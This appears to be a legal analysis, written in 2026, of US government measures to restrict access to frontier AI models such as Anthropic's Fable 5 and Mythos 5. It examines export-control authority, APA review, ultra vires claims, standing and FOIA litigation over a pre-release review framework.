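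One official also gave a different reason in private, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If the aim was to protect American networks from any attacker, the attacker's nationality hardly matters. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes a broader objection from Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce policy adviser, that export laws are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products".

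Commerce could write a better letter, one that would not require it to show that anything had been exported. The Act separately lets the government control what Americans do in relation to foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) put that power into the regulations. A letter based on that power could forbid Anthropic to support Russia's GRU in any way, but it would leave nearly all of Anthropic's foreign customers unaffected.

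### Who can receive the weights?

Even a well-targeted letter under section 744.22 applies only if there is an export. The Act's definition of an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the country. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Whether a model is covered depends on what the foreign person receives.

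Model weights are the easiest case for export controls, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the "cleanest fit." Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. If Anthropic copied its weights to a server in Germany, it would almost certainly be exporting them.

Letting a foreign employee in California work directly with the weights probably counts as a deemed export. The one serious doubt is whether weights are object code, because section 734.13 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, applies the deemed-export rule to technology and source code "but not object code". Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs. Like object code, weights are long strings of numbers that people cannot read. If a court treated them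 as object code, a developer could share them with foreign staff in the United States without a licence.

The government could reply that Commerce has treated weights as technology before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export control list as technology. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Commerce has not enforced it. The old classification might still persuade a judge that weights can be technology, but it would not show that Mythos 5 was on a control list in June 2026. By Mayer Brown's account, Commerce had also never before treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

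A rule about weights would also have little effect on the public. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so the company could have kept both models running while it moved some employees to other work. Rozenshtein warned that this might lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Commerce would normally have no power over weights that a developer has already posted for anyone to download. Section 744.22 applies only to items "subject to" the regulations, and section 734.7 generally excludes software and technology that people have made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Commerce might still send a letter before the developer posted the weights, because the exclusion does not cover material that the developer only plans to publish. The developer would then argue that the government was blocking publication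 itself, which raises the First Amendment questions that courts first faced over encryption software.

The Harvard Law Review essay called this exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic as well. That seems optimistic, because selling the public access to a model is different from publishing it. Millions of people could use Fable, but none could take a copy and pass it on.

### Is a prompt and a reply an export?

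When someone in London sends a question to Fable, a computer runs the model and sends back an answer. Under section 734.13, an ordinary export requires an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item. Anthropic transmits the answer to London, but the model's weights stay where they are.

If the same person asks the question from Boston, nothing has to leave the country, so Commerce must show that Anthropic "released" technology or source code. Section 734.15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, lists two ways this can happen. A foreign person can inspect an item in a way that "reveals" controlled technology or source code, or can receive the technology or code in an oral or written exchange. A customer who reads an answer about a bug in a web server does not see Fable's weights, source code or design.

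The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) introduced these definitions in a rule that rewrote much of its basic vocabulary. According to *Get Ready Here They Come*, Wiley's guide for exporters, the bureau explained at the time that an inspection has to reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. For example, someone who walks past a locked filing cabinet has not received the drawings inside it. Fable's users are in much the same position, since Anthropic lets them ask the model questions but not examine it.

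In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce also took the view that letting a foreigner use software through a cloud service is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reported that the industry widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The opinions do not bind a court, but they show how the agency understood its powers for years, and Lutnick did not explain why a language model should be treated differently.

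Phillips-Robins thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have covered chatbot access at all. On that reading, Anthropic had to keep the models themselves from foreigners but could have left the service running. Lutnick's second letter makes this reading less likely, because Commerce evidently thought that access needed its permission. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place to let trusted partners "access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and he lifted the licence requirement for them on that basis.

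The government has some basis for arguing that the Act covers remote access to a model. The Act's definition of an export uses the word "includes", which usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. The Act also requires the President to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so a developer cannot avoid them by calling its product a subscription. Congress wanted to stop foreign rivals from getting dangerous capabilities, and a hosted model can provide a capability without giving anyone a copy. These arguments would be more convincing if Commerce had put them in a regulation, but its existing regulation defines what export "means" without mentioning remote access.

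In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips over the internet, but the same power could cover access to an AI model. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both saw the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this authority today.

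The bill is useful but not decisive evidence for a developer. Only one chamber had passed it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and a vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Still, the bill is consistent with Commerce's earlier opinions, and together they make it difficult to argue that the Act had always covered remote access.

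### Distillation and dangerous answers

Commerce's best technical argument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The copy can acquire much of the original's skill even though the copy's maker never sees the original's weights. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, extract its models' capabilities this way. Commerce could therefore argue that selling a model's answers amounts to releasing the technology a little at a time.

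The Harvard Law Review essay replied by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover something close to the source code from object code, but the regulations still leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. A permitted transfer does not become forbidden because slow and imperfect extraction is possible. The comparison is good but not perfect, because distillation may work better than reverse engineering and Commerce could change its rules to account for that. Even so, distillation takes far more questions than a normal customer asks, so it would justify limits on bulk use much more easily than a ban on a Canadian's single question.

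Rozenshtein suggested that some of the model's answers might themselves be "technology," because they could contain information needed to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. This approach avoids the problem of release, since the customer does receive the answer. It also matches what officials feared. If Fable wrote a working attack tool for a foreign intelligence officer, Anthropic might well have exported controlled technology without sharing the model.

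But this argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick gave. Most answers are closer to a recipe or a French translation than to technology for a cyberattack. The existing controls on hacking tools also exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks, so much defensive security work should remain unrestricted. Lutnick named the models but did not say which controlled items their answers could help build.

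Commerce could defend a complete ban on this basis only by showing that Anthropic could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein described this as a factual dispute over the company's safeguards. The Harvard Law Review essay added that answers that do not yet exist seem to be only "potential access", which the 2016 rule left out. A court might accept a temporary ban if the safeguards had plainly failed, but its decision would depend heavily on the government's evidence about the jailbreak.

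### The exemption from ordinary review

In a normal APA case, a developer could argue that Commerce had misread the Act, skipped a required process, ignored its own opinions on cloud services and banned far more than its evidence supported. Congress has ruled out most of these arguments for export controls. Section 4821(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, exempts functions exercised under the main part of the Act from APA sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706.

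Those sections cover nearly everything, from public comment on new rules to arbitrary-and-capricious review in court. The only exceptions in section 4821(a) are for civil penalties and penalties under separate rules on foreign boycotts. The list omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so an outsider could still ask for documents, though other rules protect classified and licensing information.

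The Ninth Circuit applied the exemption from APA review in *Washington v. State Department* (2021). The first Trump administration had moved many firearms, and the computer files for 3D-printing them, from the State Department's export rules to Commerce's looser ones. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued under the APA, and a trial judge in Seattle suspended part of the change. The Ninth Circuit ended the suspension because Congress had barred APA review of both departments' decisions. The exemption does not distinguish between challengers who want stricter controls, as the states did, and those who want looser ones, as an AI developer would.

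A developer might reply that the exemption should not cover an unlawful order, because such an order is not a function exercised "under" the Act. On that reading, a judge would have to decide the whole case before knowing whether the APA applied, and the exemption would protect only decisions that were lawful anyway, which Congress cannot have intended.

The exemption also makes *Loper Bright*, one of the developer's most useful precedents, less helpful. The Supreme Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law, but Congress made that section inapplicable here. Judges would still interpret the Act themselves, but they could not set aside Commerce's order under the APA simply because they preferred the developer's interpretation.

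The export statute's exemption from the APA, in section 4821, gives officials a strong reason to prefer export controls to IEEPA, the emergency powers law. IEEPA has no similar exemption, and the trial courts that blocked the TikTok restrictions in 2020 relied on the APA. But the exemption covers only what officials do under the export statute. If they ask a company to hold back a model without invoking that statute, section 4821 does not protect the request, although the developer may have trouble finding a final decision to challenge.

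### What can a court still review?

Without the APA, a developer can still bring an ultra vires claim. The D.C. Circuit has allowed such claims against export controls but has set a very high standard. An ordinary legal mistake is not enough. The challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". It must also have no other way to get review.

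*Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how much this protects Commerce. In 2020, because of alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, the department added a Chinese textile company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The company argued that the Act allows listings for threats such as weapons and terrorism but not for human rights abuses. This argument was reasonable, because the listing provision refers to a part of the Act that names those threats and does not mention human rights. The company lost because nothing in the Act clearly forbade the listing, and Congress had named protecting human rights as one of the purposes of export controls.

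In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce*, FedEx challenged Commerce's practice of penalising delivery companies for helping others break export rules, even when the carriers did not know about the violation. FedEx argued that people cannot "aid" or "abet" an offence without knowing about it, which is how criminal law usually treats those words. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge because Commerce had not made the kind of extreme error that an ultra vires claim requires. A judge could therefore prefer a developer's reading of "export" and still rule for the government.

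The Supreme Court confirmed this narrow approach in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowning company had challenged a federal licence to store nuclear waste in west Texas. Because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, they could not use the normal review statute, so they argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted ultra vires. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, limited such claims to cases in which an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. He compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. He also wrote that the claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has closed off every other form of review.

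Section 4821 removes review under the APA but does not mention other claims. The government would probably argue that it bars every other form of review too, but in both 2022 cases the D.C. Circuit went on to consider whether Commerce had clearly violated the Act. A developer should at least be able to get a court to consider the same question. It would then need to identify a specific prohibition that Commerce had violated.

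An ultra vires claim needs a plain statutory command, and the best candidate is the Berman Amendment, which protects "information or informational materials" under IEEPA. Congress wrote that protection into the Export Control Reform Act twice, in similarly plain terms, although the Harvard Law Review essay treated it as a limit that export law lacks. Section 4813(b) provides that the Act "may not be used to regulate or prohibit" exports that IEEPA protects. Section 4817(b)(4) adds that Commerce "may not control" protected technology under its power over emerging technologies, the first power that Lutnick cited.

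The developer would still have to show that a model or its answers are informational materials, and no court has settled whether they are. The Berman Amendment also excludes exports that the government controlled under certain sections of a 1979 export law. Congress repealed most of that law in 2018, so a court would have to decide what the exclusion means now. If the answer is open to reasonable doubt, Commerce has probably not broken a "clear and mandatory" rule.

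A developer could argue instead that Commerce had no power over a technology that nobody had identified through the required process. That is a strong argument about section 4817(b)(1), but Lutnick also cited the military-intelligence regulation, whose text requires no such process. The developer would have to defeat both grounds, and the worldwide ban conflicts most clearly with the second, which is a regulation, not a statute. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that agencies must follow their own binding regulations. It is uncertain whether a judge would enforce that principle here, because the ultra vires cases require a prohibition from Congress.

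The argument that access is not an export is probably legally sounder than either of these, but it fits the ultra vires test worst. The Act's definition of an export does not obviously include remote access, but Congress did not forbid Commerce to treat it as one. Congress also gave Commerce a general power to take "any other action" not prohibited by law that is needed to carry out the Act. After *Changji Esquel* and *FedEx*, a developer could easily persuade a court that Lutnick was wrong but still fail to show that his error was serious enough to meet the test.

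Suing elsewhere would not help much either, because the Ninth Circuit recognises the same exemption. But constitutional claims would survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though Congress had left his dismissal to the director's discretion. The Court reasoned that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. A developer facing an export-control letter would therefore have good reason to lead with its fair-process and free-speech arguments.

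The developer could also ignore the letter and defend itself when the government tried to punish it. Commerce can impose a civil penalty only after a formal hearing, and a criminal court would have to consider whether the licence requirement was valid. The government might argue that the civil hearing gives the developer an adequate alternative to an ultra vires claim. But each violation can bring a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. If every foreign customer's session counted as a separate export, a company with as many users as Anthropic could become liable for enormous fines within hours.

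## Who can sue, and does it matter that a company agreed?

An export-control letter gives a developer a signed document to challenge, but most of the gating in 2026 was less formal. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, reportedly began approving both companies' partner lists, and then wrote a voluntary framework for developers. The companies nominally agreed to all of it.

Officials had a legal reason to ask rather than order. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory licensing that had no plausible statute behind it. Requests are also faster, and officials can change the terms from one model to the next. A week before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without a settled process, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. They quoted the former White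 House adviser Dean Ball, who had called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless".

To sue under the APA over a government request, a plaintiff must identify an agency decision that a court can review and show that the government, not the company, caused the harm.

### Is a request a final decision?

The two-part test for final agency action, which requires a finished decision and legal consequences, comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged a Fish and Wildlife Service report that called for higher water levels in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. Although the report officially only advised another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, the Supreme Court treated it as final because the bureau was legally protected if it followed the advice and ran a serious risk of violating the Endangered Species Act if it did not.

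The Court has since applied the test in a practical way. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building lot it considered a protected wetland. The agency invited them to discuss the order informally but argued that they could not sue. Meanwhile, their possible fines grew by up to $75,000 a day. The Court unanimously let them sue. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress had not meant to allow "the strong-arming of regulated parties into 'voluntary compliance'" without judicial review.

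*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) went a little further. The Corps had told peat-mining companies in Minnesota that their land contained federally protected waters, but it had not ordered them to do anything. The Court held that this finding was final, because the opposite finding would have shielded the companies from government enforcement for five years. They also risked severe penalties if they went ahead without a permit.

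These cases help a developer only if it would face legal consequences for ignoring officials. Suppose someone at Commerce phones OpenAI and asks it to release a model to twenty partners now and to the public a month later. Even if Commerce has firmly made up its mind, OpenAI breaks no law by refusing.

The D.C. Circuit considered a similar request in *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003). Officials told a company that they intended to find its sprinklers hazardous and asked it to take corrective action voluntarily. The court held that the company could not sue yet because the agency had not issued an order or reached a binding decision. An APA challenge to the phone call would probably fail for the same reason. Even if the caller threatened an "is informed" letter, a judge might tell OpenAI to wait until the letter arrived.

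An approved-customer list is easier to challenge, at least if it has some legal effect. Lutnick's letter of 26 June was plainly final because it decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 without a licence. An official's emailed approval of a partner may decide much less. It has no legal consequence if the developer can add another customer without asking and face no penalty, but it closely resembles the finding in *Hawkes* if it protects the developer from enforcement.

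### What is the legal status of the August framework?

Press reports give a rough idea of the unpublished framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it focuses on the top models from American developers and exempts those whose weights anyone can download. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the text, cites Axios reporting that the government would review a model for thirty days in a high-security environment, log access to it, and restrict access even for the developer's employees. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define those terms.

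Officials finished the framework by 1 August, so their decision-making is probably complete. Whether the framework has legal consequences depends on what happens to a developer that stays out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only.

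A court would want evidence of how officials use the review. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down an informal guidance document because the agency treated it as binding and expected state permit officials to follow it. The best comparable evidence would be a case of a developer declining the review and suffering for it, but no such case is public.

The government can also cite an August 2026 Supreme Court decision about postal voting. According to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), the Court ruled six to three that a group of states could not sue, because the disputed provisions neither required nor forbade anything outside the executive branch. The government could likewise describe the framework as instructions to officials about companies that volunteer.

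The APA's definition of a rule includes almost any agency statement that sets policy for the future, so it covers the framework. But an agency does not have to take public comments on a "general statement of policy", which explains how officials plan to use their discretion without binding anyone. If officials in practice make the thirty-day review compulsory, the framework is no longer a policy statement, and a court could set it aside for lack of public comment. The government might then rely on the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It might also argue that the framework is the President's own action, which would put it outside the APA, although the executive order assigned the work to agencies.

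Taking comments would not be enough, because a binding rule also needs a statute that authorizes it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has not named one. The government's safest position is therefore that the framework is not binding, but it would then struggle to justify punishing a developer for ignoring it.

The APA also restricts the use of unpublished requirements. Under section 552(a)(1), agencies must publish their generally applicable rules and policies in the Federal Register. If an agency fails to publish one, nobody may be "adversely affected" by it unless they had "actual and timely notice" of its terms. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had relied on an unpublished limit in an internal manual to deny assistance to a couple because they lived just outside a reservation. The Supreme Court did not let the bureau enforce the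 limit against them.

This protection would do little for the companies that reviewed the framework with officials on 4 August, since they probably had actual notice of it. It could help a small developer that officials never invited, or perhaps a customer kept off a partner list by secret criteria. But agencies do not have to publish properly classified material, and it is unclear whether the framework is classified.

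### The lawsuit for the records

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued in the federal trial court in Washington to get a faster answer. Its complaint cites an unnamed White House official who told Axios that even if things were unclassified, the administration would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone".

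The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small outlet Bot Mutiny, describes the government's index of the records. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, the only record the government identified on legal authority. The other 28 are emails and one Commerce letter telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November.

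The government invoked the exemption for classified national security information, among others, for the framework itself. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the document later or the official was mistaken. The judge must decide independently whether the exemption applies, but courts usually defer to a detailed sworn explanation of why secrecy is necessary.

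The government also invoked an exemption that covers internal deliberations and presidential communications. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use the privilege for deliberations to withhold the "working law" they apply. Protect Democracy could cite that case if officials follow the framework when they decide who gets a model. But the privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents.

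The index could help other challengers even if the records stay secret. An official who tells a lab in writing that certain partners are cleared seems to have made a decision. But the government also said it drew the partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. That supports its claim that developers choose their partners and officials only review the choice.

### When does pressure count as government action?

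The government answers all these challenges by saying that it approves nothing and that companies cooperate freely. OpenAI's announcement of 26 June partly supports this. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which is different from saying the government had approved them. It called the limit a "short-term step" and the best way to reach a broader release within weeks. But it also said it was acting at the government's request, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the company as under pressure from the administration.

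A private company's decision can count as the government's own. The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that this normally requires officials to have coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law should treat it as theirs. Approval alone is not enough. A challenger who meets this standard can bring a constitutional claim, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Trudeau v. FTC* (2006) that the claim can proceed even without final agency action.

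In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask how the distributor had responded. The state argued that the distributor was free to ignore the notices. The Court disagreed, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. The case also helps customers and other third parties, because the publishers sued over notices sent to their distributor.

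The Court unanimously reaffirmed this principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). New York's top insurance regulator had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten a company in order to suppress someone's speech. Courts decide whether an official made a threat by considering the official's tone and power over the company, any mention of consequences and whether the company understood the words as a threat.

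The events of June provide some evidence of coercion. Commerce had shut down Fable, reportedly after Amodei refused to withdraw it voluntarily, and the model was still offline when OpenAI announced its own limits. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to take even a polite request seriously. But nobody has published what officials said to the company, and a court would want to know. *Bantam* and *Vullo* also concern speech, so a challenger who relies on them must first show that a model or its answers are protected speech.

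Proving that the government caused the harm is a separate difficulty. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they had no standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials were likely to cause them harm in the near future.

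A challenge to the partner lists would face the same problem. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos months before the government was reported to be approving its partners. A company left off the list would have to show that Anthropic would probably have admitted it without officials' involvement. That doubt doesn't arise with the June letter, because Anthropic switched off the models to comply with it.

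### Developers and customers

A developer has the clearest injury when officials block its model, but it may not want to sue a government that is also a customer and can restrict its next release. Anthropic sued over the blacklisting but did not join its customer's suit over the June letter. When The Next Web asked about that case, Anthropic pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter (*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). A trade association could sue on behalf of developers, but it would normally have to identify at least one harmed member.

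A developer that agreed to a government request may still be able to sue if it gave in to a threat, because the government then caused its loss. If it agreed freely, it caused the loss itself. Friendly public statements would make the threat harder to prove. A developer that might sue would be wise to record what officials said and object in writing when it complies.

Customers have less to fear from the government, and they can have standing even if officials acted only against the developer. The Court accepted in *Bennett* that an agency can injure someone through its "determinative or coercive effect upon the action of someone else". In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California's rules for carmakers, because cleaner cars would predictably reduce fuel sales.

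Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, makes drafting software for lawyers. Its chief executive said under oath in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026), that he learned of the June letter only when Fable stopped working. Two of the company's engineers were using the model at the time, and he had four large projects under way. His other developers were in Canada, so the letter would have barred them from using Fable even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans.

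Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reported that Legion sued on 23 June and named Lutnick among the defendants. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable and alleged that the letter went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA. Legion had a good case for standing, since it had paid for the service and lost it because of the letter. Its APA claim was weaker because export controls are exempt from most of that statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case before the court ruled on its claims.

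### Rivals and readers

A business can also be harmed because officials let its competitor use a model first. The Supreme Court has long accepted competitive harm as a basis for standing. In *Association of Data Processing v. Camp* (1970), it let data-processing companies challenge a ruling that allowed banks to sell the same service. But a business that sues on this basis needs to know which competitors have early access. Rothrock testified that Legion could not find out whether its competitors had early access, or apply for access itself. A developer that officials left out of the framework would have a similar problem if it could not show what the participants had gained.

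Readers have a weaker claim. The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in *Murthy* the Court required a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker" and rejected a claim on behalf of social media users in general as "startlingly broad". A researcher studying Fable under an agreement with Anthropic might therefore have standing, but someone who merely wanted to try it probably would not.

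### Can officials end a lawsuit by lifting the block?

A court normally dismisses a case as moot if there is nothing left for it to correct. That rule alone would let Commerce block a model, withdraw the order when someone sued, and block the model again after the case was dismissed. To prevent this, courts won't dismiss a case as moot because the defendant voluntarily stopped unless the defendant shows that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume.

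In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had put an American citizen on the No Fly List and removed him while he was suing. It promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The Court unanimously held that this promise did not end the case, because the government had not explained why it had listed him or whether he might be listed again for doing the same things.

Legion could probably have used *Fikre* to keep its case alive, because Lutnick withdrew the controls without giving up the power he had claimed or publishing the criteria he had used. Legion could also have argued that such blocks are too short to litigate. Courts sometimes decide a moot case for that reason if the same plaintiff is likely to face the same action again. The June controls lasted eighteen days, and in *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court considered even two years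 too short for full review.

Still, judges often trust officials who say that a dispute is over. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal in the arms maker U.S. Ordnance's case against the State Department because a letter from the department left no reasonable expectation that officials would repeat the challenged actions. The court also vacated the trial judge's opinion. More recently, a judge in Washington refused to block the administration's proposed $1.8 billion "lawfare" fund because he had to take the government "at its word" that it had abandoned the plan, according to Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead*. Commerce could strengthen a mootness defence by explaining why it acted in June and what has changed since.

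### What could a court order?

A block may last only weeks, so the most useful remedy is often a preliminary injunction. To get one, the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favour an order. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued over the blacklisting. At the same speed, a court would have ruled for Legion ten days after the June controls ended.

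Losing money is not usually irreparable harm, but the D.C. Circuit makes an exception if the loss threatens the survival of a business. Legion seems to have had this exception in mind when it described its harm as "existential". A developer as large as Anthropic could not easily claim that a few weeks without one model threatened its survival. It could argue instead that it would never recover the lost sales, because the APA does not allow damages against the government. Suing officials personally is unlikely to help, since the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot get damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation unless Congress authorizes them.

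Under the APA, a court can also suspend an agency's action while the case continues and later vacate it, which cancels it for everyone. Law360 reported in *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* that a coalition of researchers won a temporary suspension of a State Department policy. Legion asked the court to vacate the June letter, but the export exemption rules out both remedies.

That would have left Legion with an ordinary injunction, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). Federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions that protect everyone a policy affects, but they may give the plaintiff complete relief even if other people also benefit. The Court expressly left open whether the APA still lets judges vacate an agency's action for everyone.

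If Legion had won, a judge could have barred Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion and its Canadian engineers, but other customers might have remained cut off. If Anthropic had sued and won, complete relief would have let it serve all its customers again.

An injunction would be less effective against an informal request. A judge could bar officials from threatening OpenAI, but OpenAI could still choose to withhold its model from the customer who sued.

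## When is a decision to block a model arbitrary and capricious?

If a court can hear the case, a developer can argue under the APA that a final decision was arbitrary and capricious, even if a statute gave officials the power to make it. Congress exempted export controls from this review, so a developer would use this argument mainly against a release veto under another law, or against the August framework if officials make it binding.

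### The *State Farm* test

The modern test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, but in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the rule. Officials explained that most carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. All nine justices found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly.

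The Court described four ways an agency's decision can be arbitrary and capricious. The agency may have relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, explained its decision in a way that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion.

The statute determines which factors are improper. Under a law about attacks on power stations, officials could consider a model's hacking ability and the quality of its safeguards, but not its maker's criticism of the President or a rival's wish for time to catch up. A law that mentioned only national security would give them much more freedom.

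An agency can ignore far-fetched alternatives, but not one like the airbags in *State Farm*, which its own rule already allowed. If officials thought a model's safeguards were weak, the comparable options would be to ask the developer to fix them or to limit access to trusted users until it did. Officials should also consider what cybersecurity defenders would lose if the model were blocked. Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, cites Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security. She said that the kind of information Fable reportedly gave about software flaws is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers.

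A decision to block a model is often easiest to challenge on its evidence. Suppose officials write that a model can break into a hospital's network without human help, but their own test report shows that it failed in all 20 attempts. A judge could reject that explanation without knowing much about AI.

Implausibility is harder to prove, because the developer must show that no reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic came close to arguing this in the blacklisting dispute when it told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had declared Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The government could answer that replacing software takes time.

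### Later reasons, changed positions and unequal treatment

A court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. The commission relied on old court decisions that the Supreme Court thought did not support its order. The commission's lawyers later offered a better reason, but the Court refused to consider it because the commission had not relied on it when it made the order.

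The commission then reached the same result with proper reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A developer that wins on this ground may therefore gain only time. Officials can also explain their original reasons more fully in court, but under *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), they must make a new decision if they want to rely on new reasons.

An agency may also change its policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent after years of tolerating them. An agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons. It needs a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The Court applied the same principles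 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), a case about e-cigarettes.

Suppose Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model in May and formally found its safeguards adequate. If Commerce blocked the model in June, it would have to explain what had changed. An encouraging remark from one tester would matter much less than a formal finding. Commerce would also find it harder to justify withdrawing a model that businesses already rely on than delaying one that has not been released.

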